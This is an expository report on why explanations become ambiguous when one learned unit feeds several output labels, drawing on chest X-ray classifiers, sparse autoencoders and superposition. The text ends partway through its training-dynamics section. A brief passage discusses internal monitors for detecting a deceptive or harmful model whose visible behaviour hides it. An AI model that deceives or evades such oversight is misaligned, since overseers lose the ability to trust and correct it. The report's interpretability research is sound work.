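# Ambiguous explanations when one learned concept serves several output labels

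## Labels, tasks and the units inside a network

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into numbers and passes them through a series of layers to produce one or more outputs. Developers often train a single network to give many outputs, which then draw on the same internal numbers. People usually explain a prediction by pointing to one of these numbers, or to the part of the input that made it large. That can be a good explanation when the network has one output, but when it has fourteen, the explanation may leave open which of them the number supported.

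In *Deep learning to detect left ventricular structural abnormalities in chest X-rays*, Bhave, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) built a network that detects severe left ventricular hypertrophy, in which the wall of the heart's main pumping chamber is too thick, and dilated left ventricle, in which the chamber is too wide. To check what the network relied on, they made a heatmap for each of the three measurements behind the diagnoses, two of wall thickness and one of chamber width. Each heatmap colours the parts of the X-ray that the output is most sensitive to. The three heatmaps for any given X-ray were "very similar". In the network's deepest layer, they covered a broad area in the middle of the chest, roughly the outline of the heart.

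Suppose the network flags both conditions in one patient, leaving the doctor with two diagnoses and one highlighted region. The network may compute a single quantity, such as "large heart shadow", and count it toward both diagnoses. Or it may compute one quantity for the wall and another for the chamber, with both heatmaps highlighting the heart because it contains both structures. The heatmaps are consistent with either explanation. If the patient's heart shadow were large for some other reason, such as fluid around the heart, a network using a single shared quantity would get both diagnoses wrong.

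Several findings sometimes share a region, and a good explanation should then highlight it for each one, so an overlap is not in itself a mistake. For example, *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* includes an X-ray on which the radiologists' boxes for four different findings overlap.

### Three ways to attach outputs

In multi-class classification exactly one label is true of each input. The network computes a score z for every label, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

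p_t = exp(z_t) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The probabilities add up to one, so one label can gain only at the expense of the others.

Multi-label classification allows several labels to be true of the same input, as they often are in medicine. In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) first trained a network with a single output, for pneumonia. To cover 14 diseases, they widened the last layer to 14 scores. They put each score z separately through a sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), so the resulting probabilities need not add up to one, and trained the network on the sum of 14 yes-or-no losses.

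An invented example shows how softmax differs from sigmoids. Three labels have scores of 2, 2 and 0, which softmax turns into probabilities of about 47%, 47% and 6%. Raising the second score to 4 lowers the first label's probability to about 12%, although its own score has not changed. With sigmoids, the first label's probability stays at about 88%.

Sigmoid outputs, often called "independent", are independent only in this final step. The diseases tend to occur together. *C²A* (Gogineni, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) reports that in CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, 64% of the studies that showed consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material) also showed atelectasis (a collapsed part of the lung). The 14 scores also come from the same inner layers.

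Multi-task training is more general. The tasks share their inner layers, but each has its own output layer, or head, so the outputs can be of different kinds, such as a category and a length. The heart network is an example. It condenses the X-ray into one vector (a list of numbers), adds the patient's age and sex, and estimates three lengths from the result. The probabilities of the two conditions follow from those lengths. Multi-task training overlaps with multi-label classification, since 14 yes-or-no labels could also count as 14 small tasks. The shared inner layers matter more for explanations than this distinction does.

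### The last layer

In many of these networks the final step is simple enough to write down in full. The score for label t is

z_t = Σ_k w_tk h_k + b_t

Here h_k is the activation of unit k, or how strongly the unit responds to this input. The readout weight w_tk multiplies this activation to raise or lower the score for label t, and b_t is a constant for that label. The product w_tk h_k is the unit's contribution to label t's score on this input. "Unit" means any single internal quantity that can be named in an explanation.

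In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a network of this form. Its last inner layer has 1,024 units, which feed 14 scores through 14,336 readout weights. Each unit has one activation per X-ray and 14 readout weights, one for each disease.

For example, a unit might have an activation of 2.0 on an X-ray, and readout weights of 0.9 for fluid around the lung, 0.8 for fluid inside it and −0.5 for a collapsed lung (again, invented numbers). Its contributions are then 1.8, 1.6 and −1.0, so it is evidence for the first two diseases, to nearly the same degree, and against the third. An explanation that includes only the unit's high activation omits how the unit affects each label.

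A unit's activation changes from input to input, while its readout weights stay fixed after training. Even a unit with a huge readout weight contributes nothing on an input where its activation is zero. Softmax probabilities don't change when the same amount is added to every score, so in a multi-class network only the differences between a unit's readout weights affect them. With sigmoid outputs, each readout weight affects its own label's probability separately.

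The formula also accounts for the matching heatmaps. In an image network, each unit of the last layer is usually the average of a channel, a grid that records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place in the image. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, skipped the averaging and applied the readout weights at each place separately:

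M_t(x, y) = Σ_k w_tk f_k(x, y)

where f_k(x, y) is the activation of channel k at position (x, y). They called the result a class activation map. Added up over all positions, it gives back the label's score, apart from the constant and a fixed factor for the size of the grid. Chapagai and colleagues therefore call the map a spatial rearrangement of the score, and not an independent check on it.

Look at what the sum runs over. It adds up the channels, so the map keeps the location of the evidence and throws away the identity of the units. Two labels can get the same map because one channel has similar readout weights for both, or because two different channels fired in the same place. No amount of staring at the maps will settle which. (The heart network's heatmaps came from a later variant of the method, but that variant sums over channels too.)

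Gogineni and colleagues hold that standard X-ray networks often produce "a single, compromised saliency map" for the whole image, because they compute every score from one averaged vector. That explanation seems too strong, since each label has its own readout weights, which can make the maps differ. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlights the round top and the map for "palace" highlights the flat part below. The evidence in *C²A* is also a handful of example images. But others report the problem too. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Cross- and Intra-image Prototypical Learning for Multi-label Disease Diagnosis and Interpretation*, repeat a warning from earlier work that heatmaps can be essentially the same for different classes, and *PulmoSight-XAI* (2026) describes heatmaps for pneumonia and lung lesions that extend into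 areas showing other diseases.

Better numbers exist on a related question, whether a disease's heatmap falls where that disease is. In *Learning from the Right Regions*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) compared heatmaps with radiologists' boxes for 14 abnormalities. In four networks with ordinary training, only 5% to 14% of the heatmap lay inside the boxes for the right abnormality. The rest could be anywhere, including on healthy tissue, so this does not measure confusion between diseases. Chapagai and colleagues used a more forgiving test, whether the heatmap's highest point fell inside the radiologists' outline. It did for 58% of findings with their better network, compared with 89% when other radiologists marked the point. Both results suggest that a highlighted region is weak evidence about what a network computed there, which is one reason to study units instead.

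### What explanations name

Researchers disagree about which internal quantity to name. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) sort the field by the quantity researchers have chosen, from whole layers down to single neurons. A neuron is one number in a layer's list of activations. Neurons are easy to work with because they are already part of the network and anyone can examine them one by one. A channel, the counterpart in image networks, is one pattern detector applied at every position. A prototype is a learned vector that the network compares with parts of the input, and it is usually shown to users as a piece of a training image.

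A direction is a weighted combination of many neurons, and its activation is the weighted sum of their activations. Directions became popular because single neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not quite orthogonal. A layer with a thousand neurons has infinitely many directions, none of them labelled, so researchers need an extra tool to pick out the ones worth naming.

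The sparse autoencoder is the best-known tool of this kind. It is a small second model that researchers train on the activations of a network they leave unchanged. It has two parts. An encoder converts the activation vector h into a much longer list of feature activations f, and a decoder tries to rebuild h as a weighted sum of learned directions d_j:

h ≈ b + Σ_j f_j d_j

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the feature activations, so that only a few features are active on any one input. The full set of directions is called the dictionary, and each direction is a dictionary feature. People must then work out what the features mean. According to *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), they either collect the inputs that activate a feature most or change the feature and observe the effect.

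That training objective does not require features to match human concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress that good reconstruction is not the same as recovering the true underlying features. They cite an experiment on synthetic data, in which the researchers knew the true features because they had built them in. One common type of sparse autoencoder recovered 98% of these features when it could use 20 per input, and 23% when it could use 50. Researchers cannot check recovery this way in a real language model, because they do not know its true features.

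A dictionary feature has readout weights too. If the decoder's sum replaces h in the last-layer formula, feature j adds f_j (w_t · d_j) to the score of label t. The feature's readout weight for that label is w_t · d_j, the sum of the products of matching entries in the two vectors. In a language model the labels are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next, so a feature has tens of thousands of readout weights or more. If the feature sits in an earlier layer, these weights measure only its direct effect on the scores and leave out its effects through the layers in between.

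Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, build their account on this calculation. They say a feature has a reading side, which determines when it becomes active, and a writing side, which determines what it then adds. Researchers usually describe a feature by asking a language model to summarize the texts that activate it most, which covers only the reading side. From the weights alone, Liu and Deng could see that a feature in Google's Gemma 2 pushes the model toward words such as "freezer", "ice" and "frozen". They also tested such predictions by switching features off. Switching off a feature changed the score of its top token more than switching off a comparison feature of matched size did in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The tests used the text that activated each feature most strongly, so effects on ordinary text may well be smaller. Only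 about a quarter of the features in the Gemma models had a coherent group of output tokens, a share that depends on the cutoffs Liu and Deng chose.

### Why a monitor needs both sides

Developers and outside auditors would like to monitor a model for harmfulness or deception internally as it runs, because its visible behaviour may not fully reveal them. The simplest such monitor reads the activation of one unit and raises an alarm when it passes a threshold. Whoever sets it up has to know what the unit's activity means and which outputs the unit drives.

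Mueller and colleagues give the example of a language model that declines a user's request. The refusal could be caused by a concept of toxicity inside the model, or by something that merely tends to accompany toxicity, such as the mention of a particular demographic group. The two would look alike on most test inputs. A monitor that relied on the second would flag harmless questions about that group and miss toxic requests that never mention it.

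The question about outputs needs a different kind of evidence. The standard method is to run the model normally, run it again with the unit set to some other value, and compare the outputs. For a unit in the last layer, the formula already gives the effect, since setting the unit to zero lowers the score of label t by exactly its contribution, w_tk h_k. For a unit in an earlier layer, researchers have to measure the effect separately for every output they care about, and most measure it for only one. Suppose a developer finds a unit that drives refusals and reduces its activation because the model refuses too much. If the same unit also contributed to the model's warnings about dangerous medical advice, those warnings would weaken too, but a developer who counted only refusals would judge the change a success.

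Interventions can mislead as well. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a case in which an edit changed a model's answer by activating a dormant pathway, so the successful experiment identified a mechanism that the model did not normally use. Removing a unit that the model does use can also appear to change nothing if the model has a second route to the same output.

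## What it means for an explanation to be ambiguous

An explanation is ambiguous when it fits two or more accounts of what the network computed, and those accounts differ on something the reader wants to know. The highlighted heart was ambiguous because it fitted both an account in which the network computed one shared quantity and an account in which it computed two separate ones. Naming a unit removes some of the doubt, but how much depends on the reader's question.

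### One wing bar, three birds

Suppose a network identifies birds in photographs, and one unit in its last layer responds to wing bars, the pale stripes across the folded wings of some species. On one photograph, the unit's activation is 2. Its readout weights are 1.0 for bird A, 0.9 for bird B and −0.5 for bird C, so it adds 2.0, 1.8 and −1.0 to their scores. The network answers A, and the user is given the explanation "because of the wing bar".

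If every photograph shows exactly one species, the scores go through softmax, so only the differences between them affect the probabilities. The wing bar adds 3.0 more to A's score than to C's, which multiplies the odds of A against C by exp(3.0), or about 20. It adds only 0.2 more to A's score than to B's, which multiplies the odds of A against B by about 1.2. The wing bar therefore explains well why the prediction is A rather than C, but barely explains why it is A rather than B.

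With sigmoid outputs, each label's probability depends only on its own score. The unit multiplies the odds that A is present by about 7 and the odds that B is present by about 6. A photograph of a garden feeder may well show both birds, and wing bars are then evidence for each. But the explanation doesn't show which bird the wing bar belongs to. If only A is in the photograph, its wing bar still adds 1.8 to the score for B.

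In a softmax network, subtracting 0.9 from all three readout weights changes them to 0.1, 0 and −1.4 but leaves every probability the same. The unit now seems to have nothing to do with B, because its weight for B is 0. "The wing bar supports both A and B" can therefore only mean that it supports them relative to the other birds.

### Why this and not that

Philosophers studied this problem long before it arose for neural networks. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, recounts Alan Garfinkel's story of the bank robber Willie Sutton. When a journalist asked Sutton why he robbed banks, he replied that banks were where the money was. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than shops, but not why he robbed anything at all. Bas van Fraassen called the set of alternatives behind a question its contrast class. Peter Lipton then proposed a test, the Difference Condition, which says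 that an explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q's not happening. Miller gives the example of an image classifier that labels a bird a crow. The beak and feathers do not explain why it chose crow over magpie, since magpies have them too.

On van Fraassen's account, a why-question presupposes that the other members of the contrast class are false. If a multi-label network has reported both A and B, then "why A rather than B?" presupposes something false, because the network reported B too. A user can still ask why the network reported A at all, or why it reported A on this photograph and not on that one. Miller treats questions like the last one, which compare two actual situations, as a separate kind with its own definition of a good answer.

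In the last layer, the contrast between two labels has a simple form:

z_A − z_B = Σ_k (w_Ak − w_Bk) h_k + (b_A − b_B)

No other label's readout weights affect the difference between the scores for labels A and B. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) builds on this. Ignoring constant terms, the network scores A above B exactly when its activations have a positive dot product with A's readout weights minus B's.

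A related option is to explain the softmax probability instead of the score. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (2025) describes this as a weighted contrast with all the other labels. The weights come from the derivative of p_A with respect to unit k, which is p_A (w_Ak − Σ_j p_j w_jk). The unit's effect on p_A therefore depends on how far its readout weight for A exceeds the probability-weighted average of its weights for all labels. When the network is split evenly between A and B, the wing bar's excess is 1.0 − 0.95 = 0.05. When it is split evenly between A and C, the excess for the same unit and label is 0.75, fifteen times as much.

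Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, show that this also happens in a real image classifier. They extracted ten concepts from its activations on beagles, then split each concept's effect on the difference between the beagle score and another breed's score into its effect on each score. Against the English foxhound, which the network often confuses with the beagle, several important concepts raised both scores, so their effects partly cancelled out. One of the ten concepts favoured the foxhound on balance. Against the Rhodesian ridgeback, which is easier to tell apart from the beagle, the same ten concepts supported the beagle much more clearly.

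Visser and colleagues also removed concepts and measured how the margin between the two classes' scores changed. Over 202 pairs of classes, removing the two concepts they ranked highest changed the margin more than removing random ones did. The advantage over an ordinary ranking by importance to one class was clearest for concepts that favoured the rival class. These results establish that strong evidence for a label can be weak evidence for the network's choice between two labels. Visser and colleagues extracted concepts separately for each class, so it remains open whether beagles and foxhounds draw on one common set of units.

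### Four cases

The discussion so far covers the case where the unit responds only to wing bars. This is one of four cases in which a user might read "because of the wing bar".

In the case just described, the unit is a shared concept. It has one clear meaning and counts as evidence for several labels. The explanation lacks only the readout weights.

A polysemantic unit, by contrast, responds to several unrelated properties. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, show a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both dog noses and metal poles. If the bird unit responded to both wing bars and chain-link fences, the explanation would be right for some photographs and wrong for others, and a reader could not tell which from the unit's activation.

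A unit may also track several features that occur together. Suppose every bird with a wing bar in the training photographs also has an eye ring, a pale circle around the eye. A unit that responds a little to each mark would do as well in training as one that responds only to the wing bar. Neuroscience has a similar case. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* that the "Jennifer Aniston neuron", named for its response to pictures of the actress, also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.

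In the remaining case, the concept is spread over several units. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found this in the early layers of language models, where the phrase "social security" corresponds to a combination of neurons, each of which also responds to many unrelated phrases. An explanation that names only one of those neurons leaves out the contribution of the others. If five neurons contribute 0.4 each, a user who sees only one of them will think the evidence was weak.

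These cases can occur together. The "social security" neurons are polysemantic and are also parts of a spread-out concept, and a bundle, like a single mark, can serve several labels.

### Polysemanticity, superposition and mixed selectivity

Polysemanticity, mixed selectivity and superposition are distinct concepts related to these cases, though writers sometimes treat them as one. Black and colleagues, for instance, remark in a footnote that neuroscientists call polysemanticity "mixed selectivity".

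Polysemanticity describes how a single unit responds, whereas superposition describes how a layer stores features. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) require for superposition that the features' directions overlap, meaning they are not orthogonal, and that a single decoder can still recover every feature to within a stated error. The overlap is unavoidable when there are more features than dimensions, which is the usual case.

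The term "mixed selectivity" comes from experiments in which researchers vary two or more things at once, such as the picture an animal sees and the task it performs. According to *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, Rigotti and colleagues coined the term for neurons in the prefrontal cortex that encode a combination of such variables. Most authors now use it, as this report does, to mean the nonlinear kind, in which the response to a combination is not the sum of the responses to its parts.

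Polysemanticity, superposition and mixed selectivity can each occur without the other two. For example, a layer of two neurons has only polysemanticity if it represents dog noses and metal poles along orthogonal directions, each at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Both neurons are polysemantic because each responds to noses and to poles. There is no superposition because the directions are orthogonal, and rotating them back to the axes recovers both features. There is also no mixed selectivity, because each neuron's response to a nose and a pole together is the sum of its separate responses.

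Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate superposition alone with three colours in two dimensions, placing red at (1, 0) and green and blue at 120 degrees on either side. Three units in the next layer each read along one colour's direction and replace negative values with zero. When only red is present, the readings are 1, −½ and −½, which become 1, 0 and 0. Each of these units therefore responds to a single colour as long as the colours appear one at a time. The two neurons in the layer below do respond to several colours, so whether anyone sees polysemanticity depends on which units they look at. The scheme breaks when colours are mixed, because a dark red (red at one-third intensity) and a salmon (full red with two-thirds green and two-thirds blue) land on the same point, and no decoder can tell them apart.

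The "grandmother cell", a neuron that responds only to one conjunction of properties, is an example of mixed selectivity without superposition. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* describes one that responds to the conjunction of "female", "actress" and "blonde-haired" but to none of the three alone. Such a cell has one meaning, and the three properties can have their own orthogonal directions. Superposition squeezes many features into few dimensions, whereas nonlinear mixing increases the number of dimensions that a population's activity occupies, as *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* explains. The extra dimensions allow a weighted sum to make distinctions it otherwise could not. For example, with one unit for wing bars and one for eye rings, no weighted sum and threshold can pick out the birds that have exactly one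 of the two marks. Adding a third unit that responds only when both marks are present makes this possible.

Superposition can make a neuron polysemantic, and people often assume that it is the cause. Gurnee and colleagues call polysemanticity a consequence of superposition. But Shi and colleagues note that polysemantic units also appear in models with spare capacity, and that nobody has measured how much each proposed cause contributes in a trained model.

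None of these terms describes the plain wing-bar unit, which has one meaning, can have a direction orthogonal to all the others, and doesn't respond to combinations. Even if a network had no polysemanticity, superposition or mixed selectivity, a user might still not know why it chose A over B.

### Why outputs do not fix the units

So far the units have been a given. But how much does a network's behaviour reveal about what its units are? Write the last layer's scores as Wh, where h is the list of activations and W the table of readout weights, and leave out the constants. For any invertible matrix R,

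Wh = (WR⁻¹)(Rh)

The right-hand side describes a network with different units, Rh, and different readout weights, WR⁻¹, that gives the same scores on every input.

A model might have one unit for wing bars and one for throat patches. Label A's score depends only on the first unit and label B's only on the second, each with a readout weight of 1. The two units can be replaced with their sum and their difference. Label A's score is then half the sum plus half the difference, and label B's is half the sum minus half the difference. If the original activations are 2 and 1, the new ones are 3 and 1, and the scores are still 2 and 1. The labels share both units in this second description, but none in the first.

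Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that, conversely, if two networks of this form give identical scores on every input, then a single invertible matrix turns the units of one into the units of the other, so the units can differ in no other way. The proof requires activations that vary in every dimension and at least as many labels as units. Language models usually meet the second requirement because they have tens of thousands of output tokens. The chest X-ray network has 1,024 units and only 14 scores, so its outputs determine its units even less.

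Other facts about the network narrow the possibilities. Most layers apply a simple function to each neuron separately, and mixing the neurons before applying it generally gives a different result from mixing them afterward. The most common such function, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. Given 3 and −3, applying ReLU and then adding gives 3, while adding first gives 0. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which changes of units each function allows. ReLU allows reordering the neurons and multiplying each by a positive number, while a sigmoid allows only reordering. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) extends the list to current designs. GELU and SiLU, two smooth relatives of ReLU, allow only reordering, while the gated layers in models such as LLaMA and Gemma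 also allow rescaling by any nonzero number. Researchers say that such layers have a privileged basis, meaning that the individual neurons are special in a way that arbitrary directions are not. The running total that a language model passes from layer to layer has no such function applied to it, and Gurnee and colleagues see no reason to expect its individual coordinates to mean anything.

Godfrey and colleagues tested whether ReLU affects how well individual units can be interpreted. They rotated the units of an image classifier and counted how many still matched a concept from a fixed list. With ReLU in place, the count fell as the rotation grew. It did not fall in a version retrained without the final ReLU, and it rose in another design without one. A privileged basis makes neurons better candidates for interpretation but does not guarantee one concept per neuron. The researchers also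 joined the first half of one network to the second half of another, allowing only reordering and rescaling in between. For most layers, accuracy fell by less than about 10 percentage points. Allowing any matrix in between reduced the loss further, which suggests that networks trained from different random starts do not just have the same neurons in a different order.

Penalties for complexity also restrict the choice. In *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2023) start from the fact that, without a penalty, fitting readout weights to tangled units gives the same model as fitting them to cleanly separated ones. A penalty on the number of units used for each task favors the separated units. In the example above, the original units need two nonzero readout weights, compared with four for the sum and difference. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that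 the penalty recovers the true underlying factors, up to order and scale, under demanding conditions. These include infinitely many, sufficiently varied tasks that each truly depend on only some of the factors.

The penalty favours the explanation with fewer nonzero readout weights, which is sometimes the bundle. For example, if both labels depended on the sum of wing bar and throat patch, the sum unit would need two nonzero readout weights, while separate units would need four. Sparse autoencoders penalise activations instead, so they favour directions that are seldom active, whichever labels those directions serve.

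### Telling the cases apart

The most useful test is to find inputs on which things that usually go together come apart. In the training photographs where the wing bar always came with an eye ring, three quite different units would have looked identical:

| Marks in the photograph | Wing-bar unit | Bundle unit | Conjunction unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wing bar only | 2 | 1 | 0 |
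| Eye ring only | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Only the last two rows distinguish them, and a researcher may have to create those photographs by painting out one mark. Distinguishing the labels likewise requires photographs of A without B and of B without A. A polysemantic unit can produce the same numbers as the bundle, but the properties in a bundle occurred together in the training data, while those behind a polysemantic unit need not have. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) applies similar reasoning to whole layers. When features form a recognisable pattern, as the months of the year do, one can check whether the pattern matches which features are active together.

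The inputs used to test a neuron need to be chosen carefully. In Gurnee and colleagues' example of searching for a "politician" neuron, a neuron for politics in general will pass the test if the comparison examples are names of other people, and a neuron for people in general will pass if they are random words. A neuron that responds to nearly all politicians but also to much else is either polysemantic or tracks something broader, while one that responds to only some politicians probably tracks something narrower. Looking at the inputs that activate a unit most is a poor substitute for this kind of test. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which the top examples for random directions formed coherent patterns about as often as those for real neurons.

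To test whether a concept is spread over several neurons, Gurnee and colleagues train simple classifiers that may use only k neurons to detect it, and raise k step by step. The concept is concentrated if a classifier using one neuron does as well as one using ten, but if accuracy keeps climbing, the concept is spread out, or at least no single neuron carries all of it.

Those tests concern what a unit means. The easiest way to clarify what it does is to report its contribution to every relevant label, so that the user sees 2.0, 1.8 and −1.0 instead of "wing bar". In a softmax network, the report should give differences between labels, because adding the same constant to all the contributions doesn't change the output.

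A researcher can also change one path from a unit to a label while leaving the rest alone. This is easy in the last layer, where setting only the unit's readout weight for A to zero changes A's score by 2.0 and leaves the other scores unchanged. For a unit in an earlier layer, the researcher has to trace its influence through later units. Suppose an early unit raises both A and B. The researcher changes its activation but holds one later unit, say "small songbird", at its original value. If both effects disappear, the two labels share that step. If only the effect on A disappears, the early unit affects A and B through separate paths, and a developer could alter one without the other.

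Shi and colleagues rank claims about features on six levels. The claim that an intervention works "through the claimed pathway" is on the fifth level, well above the claim that some decoder can read the feature.

Path tests also have a weakness. Holding one later unit at its old value while the others receive a new one puts the network in a state that perhaps no photograph would produce, and the network may behave atypically there.

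### Does sharing make an explanation ambiguous?

The complaint against shared units, spelled out, goes like this:

1. The explanation names a unit that raised the score of the predicted label.
2. The same unit raised the score of another label by nearly as much.
3. A reader who asks for an explanation wants to know why the network chose the first label over the second.
4. So the explanation fails the reader.
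5. So the network should have separate units for each label.

Steps 1 and 2 can be checked by measurement. Step 3 is plausible when the labels exclude each other and the second was a serious alternative. It fails when both labels can be true, or when the reader was wondering about bird C. Step 4 follows if step 3 holds, but user studies are needed to find out whether people really misread such explanations.

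Step 5 is the weak one. The reader lacked the readout weights, which the developer already has. Printing them repairs the explanation without changing the network.

Separate units for each label could make the description worse. Birds A and B both have wing bars, and a network with one wing-bar unit reflects that. Suppose a developer forces it to have an "A wing bar" unit and a "B wing bar" unit. If both respond to any wing bar, they are duplicates. If each responds only when the rest of the photograph looks like its species, the unit already contains the classification it was supposed to explain. In the extreme case, when there are as many units as labels and W is invertible, the freedom of basis allows R = W. Each new unit is then the score of one label, with a readout weight of 1 for that label and 0 for the rest. No unit is shared, and every explanation has the form "A, because the score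 for A was high".

Shared concepts can also be the most informative thing about a prediction. Visser and colleagues suggest that their network confuses beagles with foxhounds partly because it has few concepts that separate them. An explanation in terms of breed-specific units could hide this shortage.

The complaint applies more strongly to polysemantic units and bundles, because listing their readout weights doesn't resolve the ambiguity. If the unit tracks wing bars and eye rings together, its contributions of 2.0 and 1.8 are correct, but the name "wing bar" is still wrong. Even an accurate description can leave a practical problem. A developer who wants the network to rely less on wing bars for A, but not for B, can change one readout weight if the unit is in the last layer. If the sharing happens earlier and both labels depend on the same later steps, there may be no single weight to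 change.

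## Why training on many labels produces shared units

A network starts with random weights, and nobody assigns its units to labels. Training repeatedly computes a loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are, and uses the gradient, the list of the loss's derivatives with respect to the weights, to change every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Whether two labels end up sharing a unit depends largely on the gradient that reaches that unit.

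### The gradient that reaches a unit

With sigmoid outputs, the loss is a sum of yes-or-no losses. Write σ for the sigmoid, and let y_t be 1 if label t is true of the input and 0 if it is false. Then

L = −Σ_t [y_t log σ(z_t) + (1 − y_t) log(1 − σ(z_t))]

Differentiating with respect to one score gives σ(z_t) − y_t, the predicted probability minus the truth. Raising h_k by a small amount raises z_t by w_tk times that amount, so the chain rule gives

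∂L/∂h_k = Σ_t w_tk (σ(z_t) − y_t)

Training moves the activation in the direction opposite to the sign of this derivative. A label's term is negative, and so pushes the activation up, when the label is true and its readout weight is positive, or when the label is false and its readout weight is negative. Two labels push a unit's activation in the same direction when their terms have the same sign, and in opposite directions when the signs differ.

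Take the wing-bar unit again, with readout weights of 1.0, 0.9 and −0.5, early in training when every label's probability is still 50%:

| Birds in the photograph | Term for A | Term for B | Term for C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.25 | −1.20 |
| A only | −0.50 | +0.45 | −0.25 | −0.30 |
| B only | +0.50 | −0.45 | −0.25 | −0.20 |
| C only | +0.50 | +0.45 | +0.25 | +1.20 |

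During training, a photograph of both A and B pushes the unit's activation up four times as hard as a photograph of A alone. The layers below determine what the unit responds to, but through this unit they receive only the sum of the labels' gradients, which doesn't show which labels it came from.

Unlike the weights into a shared unit, each readout weight is updated using the error of only one label. The derivative for w_tk, the weight from unit k to label t, is (σ(z_t) − y_t) h_k, which contains only label t's error. If a unit helps predict label A but hurts predictions of label B, training can therefore lower B's readout weight without changing what the unit detects. As that weight approaches zero, so does B's influence on what the unit detects, and the unit can end up serving only the labels it helps predict.

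The same formulas hold for softmax, with p_t in place of σ(z_t). The errors then sum to zero across the labels, so a unit with equal readout weights for all labels receives no gradient. Two mutually exclusive bird labels can still share a unit that separates both from C.

### Labels that appear together

Suppose labels A and B are true of exactly the same training photographs. The best possible score for A is then also the best for B, so a network that computes one quantity and uses it for both labels can reach as low a loss as any other. A network with two separate units can reach the same loss, but not a lower one.

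Suppose the labels for birds A and B agree on 90 of 100 photographs: 45 show both birds, 45 show neither, 5 show only A and 5 show only B. A merged unit gives both labels the same score, which can be right on all 90. On the other 10, it does best by giving each label a probability of 50%, for a loss of 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, per photograph. Its total loss is then about 13.9, all from those 10 photographs. A network that ignored the photographs and always answered 50% would have a total loss of 138.6, so the merged unit removes 90% of that loss.

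Those 10 also don't correct the merged unit. If both labels have the same readout weight w, the unit's gradient on a photograph of A alone is w(0.5 − 1) + w(0.5 − 0), which is zero. Both predictions are no better than chance, but their errors have opposite signs and cancel in the unit's gradient.

The network can separate the two labels only through another unit that responds differently to A alone and B alone. Random starting weights usually provide a unit whose responses differ slightly in this way, and the 10 photographs push its readout weights for the two labels apart. As the errors on the 90 easy photographs shrink, the 10 hard ones make up more of the remaining gradient, so the labels should merge early in training and split later, if training lasts long enough. In the CheXpert X-rays, the 36% of consolidation studies without atelectasis help separate the labels in the same way as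 the photographs of A alone.

Co-occurrence can also merge concepts in the tools that researchers use to inspect a network. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, studied sparse autoencoders trained on activations in which every concept has its own orthogonal direction. If such an autoencoder could use only one active feature for each of the 100 photographs, having a separate feature for each bird would make it omit a bird on the 45 photographs that show both, while a single feature for the pair would cause errors only on the 10 that show one bird. Mencattini and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that whenever the best autoencoder at a given sparsity mixes concepts, an unmixed one needs more active features to reconstruct the activations equally well. The number of additional active features depends on how often concepts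 occur together.

Their conclusion that "polysemanticity is a data problem" is incomplete. The data determine which concepts merge, but whether they merge also depends partly on the autoencoder's sparsity limit. If the limit allows two active features per photograph, separate features make no errors. A dictionary feature for two concepts may therefore be a product of the limit, in a network that represents the concepts separately.

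### More features than neurons

The usual explanation for polysemantic units is that networks have too few neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, worked it out for very small networks. They generated inputs with n features, each of which is zero with probability S (its sparsity) and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the n values into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to restore them:

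h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The loss is Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)², summed over the inputs, where the importance I_i weights the squared error on feature i. Every feature is also an output here, so a neuron that stores two features contributes to two outputs.

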